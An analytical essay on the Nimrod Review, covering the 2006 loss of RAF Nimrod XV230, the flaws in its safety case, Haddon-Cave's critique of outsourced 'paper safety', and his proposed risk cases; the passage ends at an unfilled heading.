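# Risk cases and the SHAPED principles in the Nimrod Review

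## The loss of Nimrod XV230 and the safety case that missed the danger

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) is the report of an independent inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, a London barrister with a long record in aviation cases, wrote it after the Defence Secretary appointed him in December 2007. Under his terms of reference, reprinted in *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, he was also to assess how people compile safety cases in general, in both civilian and military work.

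Engineers finished the Nimrod's safety case in 2005, the year before the crash. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He proposed that the armed forces rename their safety cases "risk cases" and make them Succinct, Home-grown, Accessible, Proportionate, Easy to understand and Document-lite (SHAPED).

### Safety cases and their vocabulary

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Suppose a village hall committee wants to let volunteers change light bulbs from the hall's stepladder. The committee claims that the ladder is safe for an adult doing that job on the hall floor. It argues that a stepladder hurts people mainly by giving way or sliding, and that it has dealt with both dangers. Its evidence is the maker's load rating, a dated inspection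 of the rungs, and a rule that a second person holds the base. The argument lets a newcomer check whether the evidence covers what matters. If the committee gave no evidence, the newcomer would have only its assurance. The safety case doesn't cover a volunteer who carries the ladder outside to clear a gutter, because that is a different job on different ground.

The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, the UK's regulator of military flying, gives much the same account and draws on the work of Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. It also borrows a comparison from Haddon-Cave. A safety case resembles a case in court, except that the system is not presumed innocent, and whoever wants to operate it has to prove that it is safe. British regulators came to this approach gradually. Before 1974 they mostly prescribed specific precautions,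 industry by industry, and usually after an accident. Later law set goals and left operators to show how they met them. Offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform had killed 167 people.

An aircraft's safety case can involve a great deal of evidence, so engineers also write a safety case report, which summarises the case at one point in time and refers to the evidence. People often say "safety case" when they mean the report, but Kelly warns that a report can exist without a safety case if somebody has produced the document without working out the argument.

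Both draw on the hazard log, the running record of a system's identified hazards, their controls and whether each is open or closed. In the village hall, one entry might read "feet slide on polished floor", with the second person as its control. Under the guidance in the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, engineers close and mark an entry that is no longer relevant, rather than deleting it, and keep the log for the whole life of the system.

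Many safety engineers use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw a safety argument as a tree of claims, strategies and evidence. The main claim is at the top. Below it, a strategy shows how the engineer has split the claim into smaller ones, for instance one for each hazard, and each branch continues down through further claims to a piece of evidence.

The UK test for whether something is safe enough is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The hall committee, for example, must replace the ladder's rubber feet if they have worn smooth, but need not hire a scaffold tower to change two bulbs a year. ALARP therefore sets no fixed level of risk, and the Ministry of Defence also requires the risk to be tolerable in itself. The coroner at the crew's inquest recommended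 grounding the Nimrod fleet until certain repairs were complete. In his executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave held that this recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of ALARP.

### The fire

The Nimrod was a military development of the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On its last flight it was supporting coalition troops in southern Afghanistan. The Ministry of Defence's accident summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230*, gives the following timeline. At 11:11:33 GMT, about 90 seconds after the aircraft took on 22,000 lb of fuel from a Tristar tanker, the crew received almost simultaneous warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in the elevator bay. Smoke entered the cabin and the aircraft lost pressure. At 11:14:10 the crew sent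 a Mayday and turned towards Kandahar. A Harrier pilot saw flames at the root of the starboard wing at 11:16:54, and 45 seconds later he reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

The crew had followed their drills, but no drill could have helped. The fire was in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment where the starboard wing meets the fuselage. Nobody could reach the bay in flight, and it had no fire detector or suppression system, so the first warnings came from other parts of the aircraft. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the offshore industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) said that it was already too late to save the crew before the first warning came.

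The heat in the bay came from the cross-feed duct. This pipe carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them, according to a briefing from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). Haddon-Cave put the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees. The aircraft's builder, Hawker Siddeley, fitted the duct in about 1969. Its successor, British Aerospace, connected the duct to a Supplementary Conditioning Pack, an extra air-conditioning unit, in about 1979 and gave the fleet permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave counted all three steps as design flaws that played a crucial part in the loss.

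The source of the fuel is less certain. Fighting kept the RAF's Board of Inquiry from visiting the crash site, and most of the wreckage soon disappeared, probably taken by local people. The Board worked instead from the accident data recorder, part of a mission tape, and evidence from witnesses and the first troops on the scene. It identified two possible sources. Fuel could have overflowed during refuelling through a pressure-relief valve (the "blow-off" valve) on the No. 1 tank, forward of the dry bay, and run back along the fuselage, or a coupling in the fuel pipes could have leaked. In either case, according to the ministry's statement on WiredGov (2007), the fuel probably reached the hot pipe through a gap between two types of insulation.

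The Board considered the overflow and a leaking coupling equally likely sources of the fuel. Haddon-Cave, who had evidence that the Board had lacked, judged the overflow the most likely source and a leaking coupling the second most likely. He had no doubt that the duct was the ignition source.

Whether the fuel overflowed or leaked changes what kind of accident this was. A leaking coupling is a broken part, which a mechanic might have found. If the fuel overflowed, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the Military Aviation Authority accordingly says it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed. (Haddon-Cave's speeches call the loss "a pure technical failure", apparently to rule out enemy fire rather than to say that a component broke.) No search for worn parts would have caught that kind of fault. To find it, somebody had to look at the valve and the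 duct together and ask where the fuel would go, which a safety case is supposed to make people do.

### Making the Nimrod Safety Case

Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in 2001. The type had been flying for about thirty years by then, so the safety case's writers could no longer influence the original design. They had to examine an old and much-altered aircraft and work out what could go wrong with it.

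BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, carried out Phases 1 and 2 and wrote the baseline safety case reports. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team (IPT), the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft type, was responsible for the third phase. It had to "sentence" the hazards that BAE Systems had left outstanding, which meant deciding how serious each one was and whether the ministry could accept it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took four years and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance.

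In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the safety case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer. His report was more exact. It found that the IPT did the last phase itself, and it held both the contractor and the IPT substantially responsible for the result.

### What the case got wrong

Chapter 5 of the Military Aviation Authority's manual has the most reliable short list of the errors, several of which concern the bay where the fire started.

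The safety case recorded that a fire detection and suppression system protected that part of the aircraft, but no such system existed there. Haddon-Cave described the fault a little differently in 2017, telling an audience that the case had not addressed the absence of a suppression system. The two accounts are consistent, since anyone who believed the system was present would not have addressed its absence, but the manual's version is more damaging. As the manual points out, a reader who thinks an automatic system will put a fire out has less reason to ask how the fire might start.

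The safety case also stated that the cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start. In fact, crews used it routinely throughout flight to supply the extra air-conditioning unit. The error mattered because a fire needs fuel and heat in the same place at the same time. If the duct were hot only during engine start, it would almost never be hot during air-to-air refuelling, and an overflow from the tank would seem unlikely to cause a fire. Because the duct was hot throughout flight, every refuelling brought fuel and heat together. The manual treats the mistake as a sign that nobody had consulted the people who flew the aircraft, any of whom could have corrected it.

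According to the safety case, insulation kept the surfaces of the hot ducts cooler than the air inside them, which implied that the surfaces could not easily ignite fuel. The safety case did not mention that the insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some stretches of duct.

The writers also rated a leak from the fuel pipes "improbable", although the fleet's own records showed that leaks were more frequent than that rating implied. They did not identify the blow-off valve as a danger to the dry bay behind it. Fuel had come out of that valve during earlier refuellings, and experience in service had shown that fuel running back along the outside of the fuselage could get in again through joints and seals further aft.

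Most of these mistakes were simple errors in describing the aircraft. Someone could have found out whether a compartment had a fire extinguisher, when a pipe was hot and whether its lagging was intact by inspecting the aircraft with a torch and talking to a flight crew for an hour.

The safety case also had unfinished entries. BAE Systems left over 30% of the hazards "Unclassified", with no judgment of how serious they were, and 40% "Open", with no demonstration that they were under control. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified. The safety case had therefore recorded the danger but failed at the next step, which was to assess it. The IPT later classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that George Baber, who led the team, later said the explosion risk in the dry bay had been recorded as "improbable" and that a higher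 grade would have led to further action.

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and, in another passage, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes, "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He also claimed that with proper skill, care and attention it would have exposed the fire risks and the loss of XV230 "would have been avoided". Although he made this claim in hindsight, it is well supported, because the hazard had already been identified and numbered. Uncertainty about the source of the fuel does not weaken it much, because the overflow and the leaking coupling both needed the same hot duct to start a fire, and an engineer who had dealt with the duct would have dealt with both.

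### "Safe anyway"

Every error in that list makes the aircraft look safer than it was. Part of the pattern comes from selection, since the manual's compilers were explaining an accident and had no reason to list hazards that the safety case's writers had exaggerated. But carelessness should also produce some errors in the other direction, and Haddon-Cave did not think carelessness was the whole explanation. He found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. A safety case is meant to put the burden of proof on the operator, but people who assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe were only documenting what they thought they already knew, and the work became what he called a paperwork and "tick-box" exercise.

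A long record of safe flying is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a particular kind of accident, the standard statistical bound shows, at 95% confidence, only that such accidents happen less than about once in 100,000 hours. A large fleet can fly 100,000 hours in a few years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights a similar point from the review, that an analyst who looked only at past incidents could have called the space shuttle Challenger safe the day before it broke up in 1986, or Piper Alpha safe the day before it burned in 1988.

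The Nimrod's equipment and workload both changed during those thirty years. The extra air-conditioning unit dated from about 1979 and the permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989. From the late 1990s the RAF used the fleet much more heavily, over Kosovo and then Afghanistan and Iraq, while the ministry kept postponing its retirement and the airframes grew harder to maintain. XV230 was destroyed by a combination of age, a hot duct and in-flight refuelling, which had a much shorter history than the Nimrod itself.

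Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed nobody. Haddon-Cave called this the "normalisation of deviance", a term from studies of the space shuttle accidents, meaning that people see a fault so often without disaster that they stop regarding it as a fault. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, the duct to the air-conditioning unit ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought that this should have been a "wake up call", but the IPT's completed safety case rated the fire hazard from the same ducting as "Tolerable".

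## Haddon-Cave's argument against outsourced paper safety cases

Haddon-Cave thought the armed forces had many safety cases like the Nimrod's, and in Chapter 22 of his report he listed twelve shortcomings that they shared. He called the result "paper safety", meaning documents that reassure people without making anything safer. In his 2017 speech, he said military safety cases were generally "big fat, glossy, consultant-produced documents" that described equipment as safe when it clearly was not. He said they had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security.

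He was more careful about numbers in 2009. The list, as Aerossurance gives it, applied to "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, which might mean a quarter of them or nearly all. The armed forces were also fairly new to safety cases. The safety consultancy Risktec pointed out in *The folly of ‘paper safety’* that industries with a longer history of using them had struggled too. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, practice across industries was still mixed in 2025, and many organisations did not use their safety cases effectively.

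Several of the twelve shortcomings are aspects of the same problem. Together they form an argument about how a bad safety case gets produced and why nobody notices.

### Paying for paper

Haddon-Cave wrote that safety cases were too long and repetitive, often for a commercial reason. Consultants padded them for "invoice justification" and to give the reports a "thud factor", the noise a heavy document makes when it lands on a desk.

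Haddon-Cave did not spell out the economics, but they are easy to infer. A project team usually hires a consultant because it lacks the time or expertise to do the analysis itself, so it can judge the report's length more easily than its quality. The customer pays on delivery, but a missed hazard may not kill anyone for decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the Nimrod's cross-feed duct 37 years before the fire. A consultant who does find a serious hazard also gives the customer an expensive problem, perhaps a redesign or a grounded fleet. Even if everyone is honest, customers with a mild preference for consultants who finish on time with good news will give those consultants more of the next contracts.

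Haddon-Cave complained that people drew up safety cases only to comply with the rules, followed a mechanical format, and tended to produce "the answer which the customer or designer wants". He said that in some consultancies, secretaries had prepared them. If a secretary can complete a safety case by filling in a template, it requires no engineering judgment.

Haddon-Cave also complained that safety cases had become self-fulfilling prophecies. The people writing them argued that a platform (the military word for an aircraft, ship or vehicle type) was safe, when they should have been asking why a hazard might make it unsafe. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and credit evidence for what one already believes. It has the same effect as the commercial motive, but it influences people with no financial interest just as much.

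He also thought that safety cases cost far too much for the risks or modifications they dealt with. The Nimrod is a poor example of this, because its safety case cost about £100,000 a year, enough to pay for one or two engineers, which isn't extravagant for a fleet of large, old aircraft. One could as easily say that the ministry bought too little work as too much, but the spending was wasteful because it improved safety so little.

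### What the authors had never seen

Haddon-Cave was harshest about the ministry's habit of outsourcing safety cases. Project teams routinely gave the work to consultants who had "little practical knowledge of operating or maintaining the platform" and in some cases had never visited or examined the type of aircraft they were writing about. The consultants worked in back offices and produced large quantities of paperwork that, according to Haddon-Cave, they themselves called "bumpf".

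An author who has not seen the aircraft has to work from documents, which explains two more of Haddon-Cave's complaints. He said the safety case for an old aircraft was often no more than "archaeology", an elaborate dig through design and compliance paperwork from decades earlier. He also complained that authors assessed old aircraft "as designed" and ignored their deterioration. A drawing from 1969 can't show which pieces of insulation have since come off. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, similarly thought it counter-productive to reconstruct the safety case that somebody should have written when the aircraft was new. They wanted people to start with the aircraft's operation, where the risks appear.

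Haddon-Cave found that safety cases made little or no use of the crews and mechanics at the operational end. He quoted Sir Clive Loader, the head of the RAF's Air Command, who had written after the Board of Inquiry that "appropriate air and ground crews" had to take part in any review of the Nimrod's safety case. Loader argued that crews know most about how the RAF flies and operates its aircraft, and that they have "the greatest personal interest" in getting safety right. The second reason concerns incentives, because someone who will be sitting in the aircraft gains nothing from a mistake that makes it seem safer than it is. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, none of the flying or engineering staff had helped draw up the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

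According to Human Factors 101, an organisation uses a safety case to demonstrate its safety first to itself and only then to a regulator. If so, much of the benefit goes to whoever does the analysis, which is another reason to keep the work in-house. An organisation that buys in the document gets the conclusions, but the contractor's engineers keep the understanding they gained from the analysis.

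### Hazards lost in the pile

Haddon-Cave said that readers could not find the important pages in safety cases because authors gave "minor irrelevant hazards" the same attention as catastrophic ones and wrote about all of them in obscure language. This made the length of the documents a bigger problem.

A long safety case can leave a reader unaware of the hazards most likely to kill the crew, even if everything in it is true. Suppose a safety case gives one page to each of 100 hazards, three of which could destroy the aircraft. A busy officer who reads ten pages at random has about a 73% chance of missing all three. If the author puts those three first, the officer can read about all of them in three pages.

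BAE Systems left a large share of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case open, many with only a vague recommendation that "further work" was required, according to the executive summary on Parallel Project Training. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the cross-feed duct, had the same labels, "Open" and "Unclassified", as hazards that may have been trivial.

### False comfort

Haddon-Cave's last complaints were that nobody properly checked or used finished safety cases, although doing either could have revealed errors in them. Auditors examined how a safety case had been produced and paid little attention to its substance. The finished document sat on a shelf, or in a database that front-line staff could not easily reach, and nobody used it to keep track of hazards.

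An audit of process can make things worse by giving everyone another reason to trust a flawed safety case. An auditor can confirm that a hazard log exists, that the right people have signed it and that every entry has a number, even if the safety case is wrong about when a pipe is hot. In 2013 Haddon-Cave told the offshore industry to beware of three "comfort blankets": complexity, compliance and consensus. He said that complying with long-winded regulations can give people a warm feeling while turning their attention from the problem to the process.

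His claim that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" depends on this part of the argument, and the Nimrod's history supports it only weakly. The claim holds only if the RAF would have been more alert to the duct without a safety case. But the fleet flew for about thirty years before it had one, and nobody dealt with the duct in that time either. The safety case failed to help, and it may have made the duct's rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 easier to dismiss. It is much harder to say whether the aircraft would have been safer without it.

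### The evidence from Ladbroke Grove

Haddon-Cave acknowledged that many of his criticisms were not new. He took earlier evidence for them from the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a collision between two trains that killed 31 people in west London in October 1999. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who had earlier investigated the Piper Alpha fire, led the inquiry and began to publish his findings in 2001. Train operators already needed safety cases by then, and Cullen heard a good deal about how they wrote them.

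One witness, a Mr Brown, the Assistant Chief Inspector of Railways, said that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". He said he knew from personal experience that the process would not work unless people did it in-house and involved everyone. Managers often failed to get safety messages through to all levels of staff, which Brown attributed largely to a failure to involve people and to documents that staff did not find accessible, understandable or helpful.

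Cullen had also commissioned a report from the consultancy Entec. It stated that employees who helped to produce a safety case, instead of just hearing about it, would have "ownership" of it and could be more strongly committed to its arguments. Several senior executives told the inquiry that they had been surprised at how valuable their employees' contributions were. (Entec was itself an outside firm, so Cullen evidently saw some use for outside experts.)

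On length, Cullen wrote that safety cases already tended to become bureaucratic and that he did not want to encourage this. He did not think they needed to set out the detailed examination of every risk. It would be enough to identify the methods the operator had used and where to find the details.

Major Holden, a transport safety consultant and former Inspector of Railways, said that audits "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what was happening on the ground. He suggested that auditors might lack skill or might believe that their whole job was to check whether the operator complied with the safety case that the regulator had accepted. The question of whether that safety case was any good was "seldom asked".

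This evidence is useful because it came from a different industry, several years before XV230 was lost, so no witness could have shaped it to fit the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave's conclusions were not fully independent of it, though. He said in 2013 that his thinking owed a "huge debt" to Cullen, and he presumably knew Cullen's findings before he drew up his own list. Brown and Holden's testimony about what they had seen over long careers deserves weight, but the passages Haddon-Cave quoted don't compare companies that wrote their own safety cases with companies that paid for them. Entec's point about ownership is also limited, since people can be strongly committed to an argument that is wrong.

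### Three organisations and one safety case

The Nimrod is an awkward example for an argument about consultants, because the outside company that wrote the safety case was BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the aircraft and made the changes that later proved fatal. BAE knew how its engineers meant a duct to work, but it lacked the crew's knowledge of the aircraft in daily use, such as when that duct was actually hot.

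Unlike an ordinary consultancy, BAE Systems was also assessing hazards that its own predecessors had designed in, which might make any company slow to look for trouble. Haddon-Cave did not make this accusation in his executive summary. He wrote there that the company's two phases of the work were "poorly planned, poorly managed and poorly executed", and that its staff had rushed and cut corners. At handover meetings in 2004, they gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that they had completed the task properly, and "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards they had left open and unclassified. He placed primary responsibility on three of the company's managers and said the episode raised questions about the company's "prevailing ethical culture".

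A contractor wanted its customer to sign off the job, so it kept quiet about how much was unfinished. This worked only because the customer did not read its reports carefully. The episode is the best support in the Nimrod story for the argument from incentives.

The customer was the Nimrod IPT, the ministry's own team. According to the summary on Parallel Project Training, the IPT let a relatively junior person manage the project without proper supervision. It did not involve operators adequately in the contractor's work, and it departed from its own safety management plan. It never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. It signed off BAE Systems' work without reading the reports carefully or checking the work in any other way. Haddon-Cave said that the IPT had "outsourced its thinking".

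QinetiQ's role was to give independent advice, so it should have caught what the other two had missed, but it never clarified what that role involved. It sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, which Haddon-Cave described in 2017 as a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon". Its representatives asked no intelligent questions at the meeting, and QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports.

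Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems and the IPT each bore "substantial responsibility" for the failure, and that QinetiQ bore a share. He singled out three BAE Systems managers, three members of the IPT and two people from QinetiQ.

### Was outsourcing the cause?

In the third phase, after the handover, the IPT itself rated the outstanding hazards, including H73, which it classed as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave called the basis for these ratings "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". George Baber, the RAF officer who led the team, later told the inquest that mistakes had been made in the hazard assessment, Army Technology reported. The IPT did this work in-house, and no contractor's payment depended on the H73 rating, so outsourcing alone probably does not explain the safety case's failures.

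Two points in Haddon-Cave's 2013 speech could support his argument. He said that outsourcing can corrode an organisation's own skills and memory, and that people had assumed they "could relax" once they had given the safety case to the original manufacturer. On this view, the third phase failed because of how the ministry had handled the first two. The IPT inherited an analysis that it had not done, had not properly read and could not judge, so its ratings were guesses. This is plausible and fits the finding that the team had "outsourced its thinking". But it places the fault with the customer rather than the contractor, since a more attentive customer could have used the same contractor and still found the hazard.

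An "in-house" safety case can still be written by people who do not work on the aircraft. The IPT's staff worked for the ministry, but they did not fly or repair Nimrods at Kinloss. Haddon-Cave complained in the same speech that decisions and budgets had moved away from the people with the most direct working knowledge to people "sitting in warm offices back home". Loader's advice to involve air and ground crews would have addressed this problem, but moving the work from the contractor to the IPT would not have, because both were far from the hangar.

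Haddon-Cave himself supplied most of the evidence for a rival explanation. The thirteenth chapter of his report, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes what followed the government's Strategic Defence Review of 1998. The organisation responsible for supporting equipment in service had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years, amid repeated reorganisations. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and let full airworthiness audits lapse. It also removed the tier of senior officers directly above Baber in the chain of responsibility for airworthiness, and Baber told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned". Meanwhile, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq gave the Nimrod more to do. Haddon-Cave called these pressures "a significant causal factor" in the loss of XV230. He thought they partly explained, but did not excuse, the personal failures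 in the IPT.

The same chapter also shows that local knowledge is not enough on its own. In 1998 an RAF team carried out an entirely in-house review of the Nimrod fleet's airworthiness. It reported low manning, declining experience and falling morale, and warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened safe standards. Notes of a meeting that September describe these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The review reflected what people on the base were saying, and Haddon-Cave heard many of the same worries from the rank and file when he visited Kinloss ten years later. The ministry had received good information from the right people but looked down on it because of who they were.

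The cuts and the outsourcing went together, which is partly why it isn't possible to say how much each contributed to the failure. Haddon-Cave listed the transfer of uniformed staff's work to industry as one of three organisational trends that the 1998 review intensified. A team with fewer people and a savings target has good reason to give a difficult job to a contractor and little time to read the contractor's work.

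Outsourcing therefore seems to have made the failure more likely, but not to have been its root cause. If the ministry had written the safety case itself, nobody would have padded it to justify a fee, but the confirmation bias, obscure language and audits of process would have remained. Officials also have their own reasons for wanting good news. One former senior RAF officer told the inquiry that by 2004 people who wanted promotion had to be "on top of" their budgets, where once they had to be on top of airworthiness. A project team leader in that position has at least as strong a motive as a consultant to find a hazard tolerable.

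### The companies' replies

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems' first response, an emailed statement about the fire: "The cause of the accident will never finally be determined." That may be true of the fuel source, but it does not answer the criticisms of the safety case, which are based on how the company did the work.

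BAE Systems replied more fully on 29 October 2009, the day after publication, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). It acknowledged "a number of failings" in how it had applied its own procedures to the safety review, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised "unreservedly". It added that the Board of Inquiry had first identified the mistakes in 2007 and that the company had already made improvements as a result.

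In its statement, BAE Systems apologised and admitted that its staff had not followed its procedures properly, but it did not respond to the charge that they had deliberately withheld the number of open hazards from a customer. The company also seems to have concluded that staff should apply the procedures better, whereas Haddon-Cave thought that a preoccupation with procedure was a large part of what had gone wrong.

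Two weeks later the company's chairman, Dick Olver, was less contrite. Asked about the Nimrod after a lecture he gave on ethical leadership, he replied that the inquiry had interviewed only 19 BAE officials, according to Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009). The group was hardly neutral, since its supporters were protesting outside the hall. If Olver did say this, the point has some force against the remarks about the company's ethical culture, because 19 people are not many from whom to judge a firm with about 105,000 employees. It has almost no bearing on the findings about the safety case, which concern a particular piece of work that the company handed over with hazards still open.

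BAE Systems could have raised a better objection, that an inquiry housed by its customer might go easy on that customer. Hugh Pennington noted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, a piece for the London Review of Books website, that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and had some staff on loan from the ministry. Pennington still thought that the inquiry's conclusions, and its willingness to name people, left no doubt about its independence. The findings support his view, since Haddon-Cave assigned "substantial responsibility" to both the ministry's team and the company.

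QinetiQ was more conciliatory. It said at first that it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from all of it. Sir Robert Nelson then carried out an independent review for the company, which assessed Haddon-Cave's criticisms and considered how QinetiQ could make its safety work properly independent. GovCon Wire (2010) reports that QinetiQ created the post of Group Safety Director on his recommendation and confirmed it on 1 April 2010.

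### Why he wanted to keep safety cases

Despite the twelve shortcomings, Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, provided it brought the work in-house and slimmed it down. In 2017 he told an audience of nuclear engineers that safety cases were "invaluable" and "here to stay". He said that, properly used, they gave people a structure for analysing, anticipating and reducing risks, but that, like other paper solutions, they were open to "abuse and lassitude".

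Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have saved XV230, so he could hardly have approved of outsourced paper safety cases. That conclusion also explains his anger at a bad one. The engineers who wrote the safety case had several years to prevent a fire that the crew had no way to fight.

Haddon-Cave's position on contractors later softened a little, perhaps because his audience was different. In the 2009 report he wanted the armed forces and their regulator to take back every safety case that industry was managing. Speaking in 2013 to offshore companies, many of which relied on contractors, he still compared outsourcing to heroin, but he advised those who "have to outsource" to write rigorous contracts, keep enough expertise to be an "intelligent customer", and continue to do their own thinking.

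## The risk case and the six SHAPED principles

Haddon-Cave set out his replacement for the safety case in Recommendations 22.1 to 22.6 of his report. He tied them to Recommendations 21.E.1 to 21.E.3, from his chapter on a new regulator for military flying. His 2017 speech reprints the Chapter 22 recommendations. Those from Chapter 21 appear in a later report by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) External Audit Panel, *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*.

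### One risk case for each aircraft type

Under Recommendation 22.1, each type of aircraft would have one concise, "through-life" risk case, which staff would revise from the aircraft's design to its retirement. If the Nimrod had had one from the start, staff would have had to revise it when British Aerospace added the extra air-conditioning unit, and again when the company added the refuelling equipment. Recommendation 22.2 introduced the new name, "risk case", which Haddon-Cave wanted to remind people that the work was "about managing risk, not assuming safety".

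Recommendation 21.E.3 added a single risk register for military aircraft. It would list only risks to life, rate them by common criteria, and cover both equipment and operating risks. This would have been useful for the Nimrod, where the danger came from the combination of an equipment risk (a hot pipe) and an operating risk (in-flight refuelling). Common criteria would also let a senior officer compare a fire on a Nimrod with a gearbox failure on a helicopter and decide which to spend money on first.

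Under Recommendation 22.3, "the Regulator/Services" would write risk cases, a job previously done by industry. Under 22.4, front-line mechanics and crews would have "a major role" in drawing up the risk case and keeping it up to date. The recommendation doesn't define "a major role", so it could range from writing the hazard entries to attending a meeting about them. The regulator would set the requirements for risk cases (21.E.1) and own the cases, while the IPTs kept them current (21.E.2).

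Ownership by the regulator is the weakest part of the plan. The MAA External Audit Panel records that Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to work in separate premises from the people who buy and fly the aircraft, to reinforce its independence. But if the regulator owned the Nimrod's risk case, it would be auditing its own paperwork, and its inspectors would have a reason to be lenient. The ministry later gave ownership to the officers who operate the aircraft. The recommendations also specify no role for the manufacturer, although in-house authors would still need its design data.

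### The old definition and the new

Recommendation 22.6 would have replaced a definition in Defence Standard 00-56, the ministry's standard for safety management, with one about a quarter as long: "A Risk Case is reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP."

| | Safety case (old definition) | Risk case (new definition) |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | "a structured argument" | "confirmation" |
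| What supports it | "a body of evidence" | no mention |
| How good it must be | "compelling, comprehensible and valid" | "reasonable" |
| What it must establish | "that a system is safe" | "that risks are managed to ALARP" |
| Conditions of use | "a given application in a given environment" | no mention |

In a footnote to his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave gives the old wording as "compelling, comprehensive and valid". "Comprehensive" appears to be a slip for "comprehensible", which is the word in both the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which refers to a 2017 edition of the standard, and the SPE briefing, which is older than that edition. The difference affects who is to blame for the thick documents. If the ministry had required a comprehensive case, authors could fairly reply that the standard told them to put everything in. But the ministry had required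 a comprehensible case, which is what Haddon-Cave went on to call "easy to understand", so authors who wrote in obscure language were breaking the standard.

The biggest loss in the new definition is that it no longer requires an argument. A confirmation can be just a signature, and the Nimrod had several of those. QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work, and the IPT rated H73 "Tolerable". Only the word "reasonable" in the new definition would exclude such confirmations. An argument gives the reader more to check. If an author writes that refuelling is safe because the duct is hot only during engine start, a flight engineer can point to the false step, which isn't possible if the author writes only that the team is managing the risk.

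The conditions of use also disappear, and they may have contributed to the loss of XV230. According to SPE, operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, together with the hot ducts nearby, may have warmed the seals in the Nimrod's fuel couplings above 70°C. Between 70°C and 80°C the seal material relaxes significantly and presses less firmly against the joint, so a coupling might leak over Helmand even if it hadn't over the North Atlantic. An author who had to name the environment would at least have had a chance to consider the heat.

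The word "risks" raises a subtler problem, because a team can truthfully confirm that it is managing every risk on its list when the list omits the one that will destroy the aircraft. Nobody had identified the blow-off valve as a danger to the dry bay. That omission makes the claim "this system is safe" unsound, but the claim "we are managing our risks" looks much the same with or without it. The new definition also doesn't require a risk to be tolerable. If engineers could find no affordable way to keep fuel off the duct, the risk would be as low as reasonably practicable and might still be too high to fly with.

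In return, the ministry would have gained a memorable definition that did not assume the aircraft was safe. Showing that risks are ALARP requires an author to go through the hazards and consider what else the RAF could do about each, rather than defend the conclusion that the aircraft is safe. For H73, this would have meant listing options such as better insulation or a fire detector in the bay. The present tense also helps, because risks "are managed" only while somebody keeps managing them. A confirmation from 2005 may therefore no longer hold in 2006.

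Haddon-Cave may have taken argument and evidence for granted, since he wanted to keep the safety case as a concept. His sentence works well as a statement of purpose, but it's too permissive as the definition in a standard, where a hurried project team might treat it as the whole requirement.

### Where the six principles come from

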